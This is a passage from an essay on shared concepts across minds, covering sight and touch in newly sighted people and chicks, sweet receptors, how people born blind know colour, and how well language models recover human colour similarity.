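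Three of them later took the test again with new blocks and no training in between, one of them after only five days. According to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*, they now recognised the block about 80% of the time. Because the blocks were new, the children couldn't have succeeded by memorising how each one looked and felt, so they had learned something more general about how felt shapes look.

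Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that Held's result doesn't answer Molyneux's question, because the children may at first have seen the blocks too poorly to grasp their shapes. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains how they could still have matched one seen block to another, for instance by the number of lines. That would have given them little to compare with a felt shape. On this view, their sight may have improved later, not the link between their senses. Held and his colleagues thought this unlikely, since newly sighted people seem to need months to learn to pick out objects in a scene. They suggested that the children were matching simpler features, such as corners and edges.

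Chicks avoid part of this difficulty because their senses are well developed when they hatch. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) describes a texture test on newly hatched chicks. *Chicks can identify an object just by touching it* says the chicks spent their first 24 hours in darkness with either a smooth or a bumpy object. Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks prove vision and touch linked at birth* reports that they could then recognise by sight an object they had only touched. At least one species therefore seems to connect felt and seen texture without having experienced them together, though humans may still have to learn the connection.

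The answer to Molyneux's question matters little for whether different minds share a concept, because he asked about a link between two senses within one mind. Even if humans are born without that link, a blind person using touch and a sighted person with no sense of touch would call the same blocks cubes, so they share the concept used to sort them. In the language of natural latents, shape is redundant across sight and touch, because either is enough to recover it.

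The children could also learn the link quickly because they saw and felt the same corners and edges. They could not learn to link colour with touch this way, since a red block and a green one can feel exactly alike.

### Why unlike substances taste sweet

Sucrose, aspartame, saccharin and thaumatin all taste sweet but have very little else in common. Sucrose is table sugar, aspartame consists mostly of two amino acids, and thaumatin is a protein whose molecules are more than 60 times as heavy as those of sucrose. All four taste sweet because they activate the same receptor, which consists of two proteins called T1R2 and T1R3. Different sweeteners can attach to different parts of it. Aspartame attaches to the outer part of T1R2, whereas cyclamate, another sweetener, attaches to a part of T1R3 that crosses the cell membrane.

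Chemically similar substances can also taste different. The amino acid tryptophan has two mirror-image forms, one of which tastes sweet and the other bitter.

Cats are indifferent to sugar because their gene for T1R2 is broken, as Xia Li and her colleagues reported in 2005. They found the same defect in a tiger and a cheetah. Cats can't taste sugar's sweetness, much as the black-and-white camera can't record the difference in colour between the red and green cars.

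The mouse sweet receptor works but differs slightly from ours, and mice show no liking for aspartame. When researchers gave mice the human gene for T1R2, changing nothing else about them, the mice began to prefer aspartame to water.

Birds also lack T1R2, yet hummingbirds live on nectar. In 2014, Maude Baldwin and her colleagues found that hummingbirds detect sugars with a receptor made of T1R1 and T1R3. In many other vertebrates, this receptor responds to amino acids and gives food a savoury taste, but in hummingbirds it has evolved to respond to sugars. The birds drank sugar solutions readily but treated aspartame much like plain water. A person and a hummingbird would therefore both group nectar with sugar water, but only the person would include a drink sweetened with aspartame.

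A chemist with no sense of taste would almost certainly form the concept "sugar" in place of "sweet". She could identify the group in several ways, because sugars have similar structures, and the common ones dissolve easily in water, brown when heated and provide energy to living cells. But her group would include lactose, which is only faintly sweet to us, and leave out saccharin. She would also group the two forms of tryptophan together, because they have the same melting point and react alike with most other substances. Nothing in her chemistry would suggest grouping one with sucrose and thaumatin and the other with quinine, as our sense of taste does.

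To find the sweet things, she would need access to the human receptor, either on somebody's tongue or in cells grown in a dish, and a reason to care what it responds to, such as a job with a soft-drinks company. She could then sort new substances more reliably than most people, but she would have converged on our concept only because something like that job required it.

Some convergence also happens by default, because sugar is a good fuel for anything that eats fruit or nectar. Bees and flies detect it with receptors unrelated to ours, and hummingbirds regained a taste for it after their ancestors had lost the usual receptor. These animals share our interest in sugar, but they have no reason to share the rest of our category of sweet things, which depends on which other molecules happen to activate the human receptor.

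### How consistently people name what they sense

Humans mostly share the same receptors, so we might expect them to agree well about sweet and red, however parochial those concepts are. Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world’s languages*, measured how consistently people name what they sense in 20 languages, three of them sign languages. They asked 313 people to describe 80 colours, 20 shapes, 20 sounds, ten textures, five tastes and a booklet of scratch-and-sniff smells. (The signers skipped the sounds, and speakers of two languages declined the tastes, mostly for fear of witchcraft.)

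For each item, the researchers calculated the chance that two descriptions picked at random from the same language would match. If there are N descriptions and nᵢ of them use the i-th term, this is

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

For example, if six out of ten people call a surface "rough" and four call it "scratchy", D is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 0.47. D is 1 when everyone uses the same word.

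Across all the languages, people named colours and tastes most consistently, then shapes, sounds and textures, and finally smells. But the 20 languages produced 13 different rankings. Farsi and Lao speakers agreed completely on the name of each taste, while users of British Sign Language struggled to name them. On average, Malay speakers named shapes most consistently and smells least consistently. Speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, named smells most consistently and shapes least consistently.

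People named colours and tastes, which we detect through one sense each, more consistently than shapes and textures. So people don't name a property more consistently just because more senses can detect it. Farsi speakers all call sugar water sweet, but their agreement isn't evidence that a mind without our receptors would have the concept.

A low score may only mean that people lack a settled word, not that they perceive things differently. Some of the differences in score seem to reflect what a community does. Shapes scored 0.51 on average in communities that make patterned pottery and 0.20 in those that don't, though with so few communities it is hard to separate the effect of pottery from that of other things that vary with it. Majid and colleagues also compared speakers only with others who used the same language, so two languages could both score 1 for every taste and still group the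 tastes differently.

### Which properties depend most on one sense?

A property depends less on one sense if humans can detect it in several independent ways, and less still if an instrument designed without reference to the human body would group things as we do. By these standards, the order from least to most dependent is roughly as follows:

| Property | How else a mind could find it | What depends on the human body |
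|---|---|---|
| Number and shape | Sight or touch, and hearing for number | Very little |
| Physical temperature | Heat flow, expansion, melting | Very little |
| Hardness and roughness | Touch, sight, sound, or a stylus | The scale at which fingertips work |
| Felt warmth | Calculation from temperature and material | The skin's own temperature and sensitivity |
| Red | Partly from reflectance | The cones, and where the borders lie |
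| Sweet | Only the sugars, by chemistry | Which other substances belong |

Physical temperature ranks near the top because it has many effects, even though humans feel warmth through only one sense. Felt warmth ranks lower, but still above red, because a mind would need only a few facts about human skin to calculate it.

The ranking of red above sweet is less certain. Red surfaces tend to reflect more long-wave than middle-wave light, whereas sweet substances share no comparable chemical property. But someone who gave more weight to how animals live could reasonably put sweet above red, because many species look for sugar and far fewer have any use for a category that groups red things as different as tomatoes and bricks.

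## What do people born blind know about colour?

Red ranks low in that table because humans have no second sense that detects it. People born blind should therefore lack the concept of red, and John Locke thought they lacked it. He suggested that a blind man could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" described how the petals feel. He also described a studious blind man who said he finally understood scarlet, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. David Hume argued in 1748 that every simple idea is a copy of some earlier sensation, so a person who has never sensed a colour can't have the idea of it.

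Psychologists still doubted in the twentieth century that blind people understood colour. Thomas Cutsforth called their colour words "verbalisms", meaning that they used the words without understanding them. But in 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts that she understood that physical things have colours but ideas don't, and that only eyes can detect colour. She also knew that milk is white, grass is green and her dog was golden.

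### A colour circle learned from conversation

Kelli might have known a few facts about colours without knowing how the colours relate to one another. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, tested 48 students in and around New York on how similar colours are to one another. Sixteen had been totally blind since before the age of six months, 16 had lost their sight later, usually in their teens, and 16 could see. Each student received 36 cards, in print or braille, one for each possible pair of nine colour names, and ranked the pairs from most to least similar. Marmor told the students to count two colours as similar if they blend into each other, as white blends through grey into black.

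A statistical program turned each group's rankings into a map, on which the distances between colour names matched the judgments as closely as possible. For the sighted students, the names formed a circle: red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple, violet and back to red. The students born blind produced the same circle, except that gold and yellow had switched places, as had purple and violet. Nine names can go round a circle in 20,160 orders, and only 55 are within two swaps of neighbouring names from the sighted order, so a group that was guessing would hardly ever come so close.

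The group result hides large differences between people. The map accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' judgments, 72% for those who had lost their sight later and 44% for those born blind. Their group's map explained more than half of the variation for every sighted student, but for only seven of the 16 born blind. Among those born blind, the fit ranged from 8% to 83%, and the best was higher than the worst among the sighted. Some of this spread may have little to do with colour. In both groups, students with higher verbal IQ scores fitted the map better, perhaps because ranking 36 cards consistently is hard.

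Three years earlier, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had run a similar test and found no circle. The six blind adults in their study put the warm colours in one cluster and the cool colours in another, with little order within either, and they disagreed a good deal with one another. Shepard and Cooper concluded that people need to see at least some colours before they can learn about the rest through language. Marmor suspected that six people were too few to show the range of knowledge among the blind. Her own figures support this. If seven in 16 people born blind know the circle well, a random sample of six will include at most one of them about 18% of the time, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, report that later research shows the same pattern,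 in which blind and sighted people's judgments of colour similarity agree on average but vary more among blind individuals.

Marmor's students had mostly not learned the colour circle in class. A few mentioned science lessons, but the students emphasised chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets more, along with advice about how to dress for sighted people. Only five of the students born blind said they had thought of a rainbow or colour wheel while ranking the cards, and their judgments did not produce a better circle than those of the ten who said they hadn't.

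Ordinary English contains information about the colour circle. Marmor points out that we can call some greens "bluish" but no yellows, because green lies between yellow and blue. A dictionary she consulted defined yellow as somewhat less red than orange. Somebody who remembered enough remarks like these could work out which colours are neighbours without knowing what any of them looks like.

People born blind also pick up subtler habits of speech. It sounds natural to call one red fruit redder than another, but odd to call it redder than a blue one. Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to rate such sentences. The two groups had broadly the same preferences, though the closeness of the two colours affected the sighted group's ratings more. Similarly, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow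 Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the widespread feeling that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people.

### Knowing a lime is green and not using it

A person can know a fact about colour and make little use of it. In *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts*, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) tested whether colour affects judgments that don't mention it. The American Scholar describes the task as choosing the odd one out of three things, such as a banana, a pineapple and a lime. Someone who thinks of colour may pick the lime because the other two are yellow, while someone who thinks of how you peel or eat them may choose differently.

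The blind participants were less likely than the sighted to choose by colour. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, all but a few could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately. Kim and her co-authors add that even those who named the colours correctly used them less. The two groups did not differ when the three things were household items, for which colour is a poor guide. Otherwise, they judged everyday objects very similarly, with correlations above 0.88.

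This is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. A sighted shopper uses colour to tell a lemon from a lime across the room and a ripe banana from an unripe one. A blind shopper gets the same information from smell, firmness and shape, and knowing the colour as well rarely improves her predictions about the fruit. It does help her predict other people, such as which fruit someone wants when they ask for the green one. She therefore has a reason to learn the colours of fruit, but little reason to sort fruit by colour for her own use.

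### Elephants, polar bears and sharks

Blind people rarely get to touch large animals, so these animals are a good test of what language alone can teach. Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of people in each group who put both in the same pile, and then checked how well the two groups' shares matched.

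| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with the other sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

(All figures are correlations.)

When sorting by colour, the sighted people made groups such as a white pile of polar bears, sheep and swans, and a pink pile of pigs and flamingos. The blind people's piles showed no such groups, and none of the 20 sorted like a sighted person. The blind participants also agreed little with one another. The average person's piles correlated at only 0.18 with those of the other blind participants, so they weren't using a shared colour scheme of their own.

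They did much better on size. When they ranked animals from smallest to largest, their average order was almost the same as that of sighted people, and 15 of the 20 blind participants put elephants above rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted. The blind participants were vaguer about individual cases. For example, only the sighted consistently ranked bears above cows.

The blind participants' answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half said that hippos have fur and 45% said that rhinos do, a sensible guess about a mammal. Asked for the odd one out in shape among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, the only one without a long neck and long legs. And 55% said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most of the sighted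 participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants were right more often on this question.

Animals may be an especially hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared the gestures blind and sighted people make for words and the features they list for them, and found the largest differences for animals. Kim and her co-authors also note that people in industrial societies know little about animals, and that blind adults may agree more with sighted people about the colours of common fruit and vegetables.

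### The colour of one banana and the next

The evidence does not support that expectation especially well. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people for the usual colours of 54 things. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that nearly every sighted participant said bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. About half of the blind participants said carrots are orange.

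The researchers then asked how likely two things of the same kind, picked at random, were to have the same colour. The groups largely agreed. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, but that two books or two cars might well not. They distinguished natural things from manufactured ones, and among manufactured things they also distinguished those whose colour serves a function.

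These answers could still have come from remembered remarks about strawberries and cars. To rule this out, the researchers described objects from an invented island civilisation, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power and a yellow device for spraying a chemical around the home. Both groups again expected a second gem to be the same colour as the first, and were much less sure about household objects whose colour had no function.

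Blind and sighted people also gave similar explanations. For natural things, about a third of each group said the colour is just that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making leaves green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. Rosen, in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, gives an example of people reasoning sensibly even when they had the colour wrong. Some explained that polar bears are white for camouflage, and others that they are black to keep warm.

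A person born blind can be unsure what colour bananas are but quite sure that two of them will match. In terms of natural latents, she knows that bananas share a variable that could be learned from one and used to predict the next, but she doesn't know its value. Under condensation, we could expect her concepts to match a sighted person's only if she had this sort of knowledge about how readings of hue are related, and people born blind seem to have plenty of it.

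Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked how many colours a given object is likely to have, which people seldom discuss. They used 30 pairs of manufactured objects with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours helps only one of the objects do its job. For example, a fairy-tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

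The 19 people born blind gave the fairy-tale books and the sweets more colours, by as large a margin as 19 sighted people did. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant. The two groups' reasons were less alike than their estimates. A sighted person said of fairy-tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind person said they are for children and "colors grab a kid's attention".

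When Hauptman and her co-authors looked only at the difference within each pair, the two sighted groups agreed much better with each other (0.86) than with the blind group (0.51). Sighted people can remember particular books and packets of sweets. Reasoning about what the makers wanted will give the right direction of the difference, but not whether the packet has five colours or eight.

### Descriptions, theories and word statistics

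People born blind could have learned all this in at least three ways. They could remember what sighted people have told them, as Locke's blind man did with the marigolds. They could infer a thing's appearance from other facts about it, as the participants seem to have done with the hippos. Or they could learn it from which words tend to occur together, without anyone stating the fact. If "yellow" and "ripe" often occur near "banana", a listener may connect yellow with ripeness.

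Some facts are hard to learn without being told. Most blind people in the 2021 study knew that American school buses are yellow, which they couldn't have inferred from general knowledge about buses. But Kim, Elli and Bedny argue that descriptions can't be the main source of what blind people know about animals. They measured how easily sighted people could describe their own piles, using the same index of agreement as the study of 20 languages. Colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. Blind people did best on shape and worst on colour, the opposite of what we would expect if they learned mainly from descriptions.

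This argument assumes that people say the things that are easy to say. An index of agreement measures how well people describe a colour when a researcher asks, not how often they mention it unasked. In conversation we tend to leave out what the listener already expects, so we say "a green banana" when it isn't ripe and just "a banana" when it's yellow. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues cite evidence that people name unusual colours more often than usual ones, and that this leads some smaller language models to call bananas green. Kim and her co-authors knew of no evidence that people talk about animals' colours less than their shapes. But Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied, after analysing a large body of text, that sighted people's language is not much help in learning the typical colours of animals. If they are right, blind people may do badly on colour because they rarely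 hear it described, and the result would be weak evidence about how well they would learn from descriptions if they heard them.

The data also can't exclude another explanation, which comes from Locke. He thought that a blind man could learn a statue's shape from a description, because he has felt shapes and can connect the words with them, but could not learn its colour. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* similarly distinguishes properties that another sense can perceive, such as size and shape, from those that no other sense can. On this view, a sighted person who hears that a polar bear is white can picture it, while a blind person learns only a link between two words, which she may forget more easily.

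The evidence that blind people infer appearance from other facts doesn't depend on this dispute, because it comes from the pattern of their errors. The blind group's colour piles followed the biological relationships between the animals slightly (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted group's didn't (0.03). Someone sorting by colour has no reason to put sheep with cows instead of swans unless they don't know the colours and are using other knowledge about the animals. An animal's kind is a much better guide to its shape and texture, so the same approach works well for those.

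Inference is harder to separate from word statistics. A listener might work out that fairy-tale books are colourful from knowing that children like bright things, or might have often heard "fairy tale", "children" and "colourful" in the same conversations. The invented island was a better test because nobody could have heard about its gems, but the participants still knew that they were gems, which people often talk about. People probably use both inference and word statistics. They hear far less language in a lifetime than a language model receives in training, so they have more to gain from working out answers they haven't heard.

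### Where the brain holds the knowledge

If a sighted person learns that carrots are orange by looking and a blind person learns it by listening, their brains might store the fact differently. Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues tested this with brain scans in 2020. They found that a region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while some other regions supported it only in sighted people. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* mentions studies in which colour words engaged visual areas of the brain in sighted people but not in blind people. One interpretation is that sighted people store colour knowledge in two forms, one that depends on having seen colours and one that doesn't, and that people born blind have only the second.

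Hauptman, Elli and colleagues studied words for light, which, like colour words, describe things that only sight can perceive directly. They scanned the brains of 21 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults, all blindfolded, while the participants listened to pairs of words and judged how similar the meanings were. The words included verbs for light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", and verbs for sounds and for hand and mouth actions. The two groups' judgments about the light verbs were indistinguishable. In both groups, a region towards the back of the left temporal lobe responded more to verbs than to nouns, and its pattern of activity differed between light verbs and the other kinds of verb.

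*Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* argues that genes alone don't fix the layout of the brain, despite this close match, because blindness changes other parts of the brain a great deal. In people who have never seen, regions that would normally process vision take part in understanding language. The brain can evidently reorganise itself when a sense is missing, yet it still handles these concepts in much the same way.

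These findings are more relevant to how humans store concepts than to whether different minds share them. Two people could store the same knowledge in different parts of the brain, and when two people use the same region for "sparkle", that is partly because both have human brains. The findings also suggest that even sighted people have a form of colour knowledge that doesn't depend on vision. This is more useful here, because another kind of mind might be able to acquire that knowledge.

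### Which parts of "red" do blind people have?

The similarity structure of colours is the best candidate for a part of the concept that different minds would share. As a group, people born blind know the colour circle, and the most knowledgeable of them know it about as well as sighted people do. But this knowledge covers only how nine colour names relate to each other. A sighted person can also see which of two particular bricks is closer in colour to a third, and a blind person could not learn that from any amount of conversation about "red" and "orange".

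People born blind have little or no concept for sorting things by colour. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person trying to match a shirt to a pair of trousers, which is easy for the sighted and impossible by touch. Marmor thinks that if her blind students had suddenly gained sight, knowing the colour names would not have let them point to the things the names describe. This resembles Molyneux's question about the cube and the sphere, except that the newly sighted person has never felt anything that corresponds to red.

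A blind person can sort by colour indirectly, though, when she can identify the object. She can pick the tomatoes out of a bag of mixed vegetables by touch and put them in a red pile because she knows that tomatoes are red. This works if things of that kind nearly always have the same colour and somebody has told her which. It fails for shirts and cars, and for an unripe tomato that feels soft. Blind people have a good idea of which kinds of thing have a consistent colour, and so of when they can trust this method. But they often don't know what that colour is, as the answers about bananas and carrots show.

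None of these studies tested the sensation of red or knowledge of reflectance, though a blind physicist can learn about reflectance as well as a sighted one.

People born blind know best what colours are for, which things reliably have them, and why a manufacturer would choose a bright one. This knowledge doesn't fit neatly under any of the four meanings. Hume's principle would not lead us to expect it, because the principle treats the idea of a colour as only a copy of a sensation. Much of what sighted people know about red isn't a copy of a sensation either. Locke's marigold example still holds in a weaker form. A blind person may well know less than a sighted person about what "yellow" applies to, but she won't mistake yellow for a texture.

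### The loss of one input

People born blind lack sight but share nearly everything else with sighted people, which gives them advantages in learning about colour that an alien would not have. They have the same kind of brain as sighted people, grow up in the same households speaking the same language, and live among objects, such as stop signs and sweet wrappers, whose colours were chosen by people who can see.

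People who lack only part of their colour vision differ even less from others in what they know about colour. About 8% of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness and confuse some reds with browns and some pinks with greys. Shepard and Cooper's study included 11 colour-blind people, whose rankings of the nine colour names produced an ordinary colour circle. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind people connect colours with emotions in much the same way as everyone else. Like people born blind, they have spent their lives hearing others talk about the colours of things such as traffic lights and roses.

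Blind people may be better than average at learning from language. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports evidence that they understand complicated sentences better than sighted people, either because they rely on language more or because brain regions normally used for vision help them process it. The people in these studies were probably also better informed than most. Marmor tested college students. Kim, Elli and Bedny tested people at a national convention of the blind, who averaged more than 15 years of education, and Hauptman, Keil and colleagues recruited at the same organisation's convention. All of this could make the results better than they would be for a typical person born blind, let alone for a mind that had to learn human language from scratch.

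These advantages matter less if the question is whether minds can come to share a concept when they have reason to. People born blind have strong reasons to learn about colour, because they have to dress for work, follow directions and talk to people who mention colour all the time. They learn a considerable amount without ever seeing it, which is direct evidence that a mind can acquire much of the concept from the people who use it. A mind with a different brain might find this harder, but the information is there in what people say.

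The studies offer very little evidence about whether people without sight would form the concept of colour unprompted, because everything the participants knew about the colour circle came, directly or indirectly, from somebody who could see. Testing this would require a community in which nobody had ever been able to see and no sighted person had ever visited. Its members would have words for rough, warm and sweet. They might notice that dark stones get hotter in the sun than pale ones of the same size and material, and invent a word for the difference. But that word would group black stones with dark blue ones, and nothing in their experience would lead them to separate red stones from green ones.

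## Do language models trained only on text recover the structure of colour?

A language model is a program trained to predict words from the words around them. A model trained only on text has even less contact with coloured things than a person born blind, who can still touch them. But its training text contains far more language about colour than such a person would encounter. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take a person about 20,000 years to read.

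A text-trained model learns about colour only from language, so it can isolate what language contributes to knowledge of colour, which studies of people born blind can't do. If the model puts orange nearer to red than to blue, the text must have been enough for it to learn that relation.

### Two sets of distances

To compare a model with people, researchers collect a distance from both for every pair of colours. In Marmor's study, students ranked the 36 pairs that can be made from nine colour names, and 93 colours would make 4,278 pairs. People supply the distances by rating how different two colours look. Researchers can ask a model for ratings too, or they can calculate distances from its internal processing. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises the list over many stages, called layers, so researchers can measure how far apart the lists for two colour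 words are at some layer. They then correlate the model's distances with people's.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to three models of the time, including Google's BERT. For the human data, they used a survey in which 51 Americans named 330 colour chips. They took the 18 most common names and found each one's average position in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match the differences people see. For the model data, they put each name into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the lists of numbers each model produced.

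They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which depends on how often the two sides agree about which of two pairs is closer:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means it agreed about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The match is real but loose. Less sophisticated methods achieved much of it. Counting which words appear within three places of each colour word scored 0.17, and fastText, an older and simpler method, scored 0.23.

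Abdou and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts each chip's position in CIELAB from BERT's numbers, and it did much better. But they represented each chip by averaging the lists of numbers for all the words the 51 people had used for it. The people had already sorted the chips by naming them, so the formula would probably have done fairly well even with a random list of numbers for each word. The word counts scored nearly as high as BERT on this test, which fits that suspicion.

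The models' representations of colour words matched human colour space less well when the words often appear in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better when they often directly describe a noun. Appearing more often in plain statements like "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because objects that matter to us are often warm-coloured and backgrounds are often cool.

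### Colours as codes

Later studies mostly gave models colour codes instead of colour words. Web designers specify a colour with a hex code such as #FF0000, which sets how strongly a screen lights its red, green and blue elements, in this case full red with no green or blue. A model can therefore receive a particular shade as text.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar pairs of stimuli are. For each of six domains, the prompt included three human ratings as examples. The best model's correlation with human judgments was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sounds of musical instruments. The consonant score is better than it looks, because two halves of the human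 group correlated at only 0.46 with each other. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour circle. Its similarity ratings for pitch rose for notes exactly an octave apart, as those of Western listeners do.

Results were better for colour than for taste, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the colours were given as hex codes. A hex code is a measurement, similar to a reading from the colour camera, in units chosen to suit human eyes, and similar colours usually have similar codes. The taste stimuli included quinine, sugar and artificial sweetener, and a word such as "quinine" contains no measurement of its taste. A model that rates hex codes is therefore more like the tomato packer with his sensors and buzzer than like Marmor's students.

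Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 standard colours and asked it to name each one from a list of 15 names. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's answers scored 0.59 against those of English speakers. Two groups of English speakers, tested in different ways, scored about 0.73 to 0.75 against each other. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most common answer for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people.

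### Matching colours without their names

A high correlation can hide a lot of disagreement. Two people's similarity judgments could correlate well because both find warm colours alike, cool colours alike and the two groups very different, even if they disagree about everything within each group. To calculate the correlation, the researcher must also assume that the model's red corresponds to the human red. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment avoids this assumption by matching the colours from their distances alone, without using the labels.

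Suppose that people rate red and orange as 2 apart, red and blue as 6, and orange and blue as 7. A model gives distances for three unnamed items: 7 between P and Q, 3 between Q and R, and 6 between P and R. There are six ways to match the items to the colours. For each one, you square the differences between the human distances and the corresponding model distances, then add them up. If P is blue, Q is orange and R is red, the total is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Swapping orange and red gives 3, and the other four matches give at least 25. The method chooses the match with the lowest total, and researchers look at the labels only afterwards, to check whether it is right.

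The alignment nearly swapped orange and red. If both had been equally far from blue in both sets of distances, swapping them would not have worsened the match, and no method could have told them apart. Similarly, if the colour circle were perfectly even, you could rotate it without changing any distances. Alignment works only if each colour has its own pattern of distances to the rest and those patterns match in some detail across the two sets.

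In general, the method looks for the matching Γ that gives the smallest value of

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. D_ij is the human distance between colours i and j, D′_kl is the model's distance between items k and l, and Γ_ik is the share of colour i that the matching assigns to item k. With 93 colours there are more than 10^144 one-to-one matchings, far too many to try. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, therefore ran 500 searches from random starting points and kept the best result.

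Their human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated pairs of colours on a screen. The models rated the same pairs as hex codes. The researchers also calculated distances from two standard colour spaces, to check whether a simple formula would do as well as a model. The table compares each set of distances with the judgments of people with typical colour vision:

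| Source of distances | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Raw screen values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours, while people with red-green colour blindness matched seven. Between GPT-4 and the colour-blind group, the method matched one colour, no better than the 1% or so expected from guessing.

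CIELAB failed almost completely, though it was designed to predict the differences people see and its correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's. Quite small differences can therefore produce a low score, and GPT-3.5's 11.8% may understate how much of the structure of colour it recovered. A high score is still strong evidence of a detailed match. CIELAB's failure also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was just applying one of the standard formulas to the codes.

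But OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and the text-only GPT-3.5 did far worse. Marjieh and colleagues attribute GPT-4's improvement to richer training on text, and their results give some reason to think that the images were not responsible. GPT-4's correlations with human judgements exceeded the two older models' average by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which images should do little to teach. When Kawakita and colleagues showed a version of GPT-4 coloured patches instead of colour codes, it matched people's judgements slightly less well.

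GPT-4 is less reliable at judging which colours go with which ideas. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, had it rate how strongly each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts, from bananas to justice. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. The correlation for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 and was generally higher for concepts that people associate with only a few colours.

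### Taste, touch and training on images

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, on a much wider range of about 4,400 words. Seven of their rating scales covered non-sensory properties, such as how pleasant or how large a thing is. Six measured how strongly people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five covered actions with different parts of the body.

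The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. On the scales that asked about neither the senses nor actions, they found no sign of this in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and scale. The same was true of only 4 of 24 combinations on the sensory scales, all from GPT-4, and 2 of 20 on the action scales.

This is weaker evidence about sensed properties than it might seem, because a model can know that people experience pasta mainly by taste without knowing which other foods taste like it. A model might also rate "pasta" badly on these scales and still know that quinine tastes nothing like sugar. Xu and colleagues tested knowledge of which sense a word involves, while Marjieh and colleagues tested knowledge of similarities within a sense. Neither study tested texture or temperature separately, because Marjieh's six domains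 include neither and Xu's touch scale combines them.

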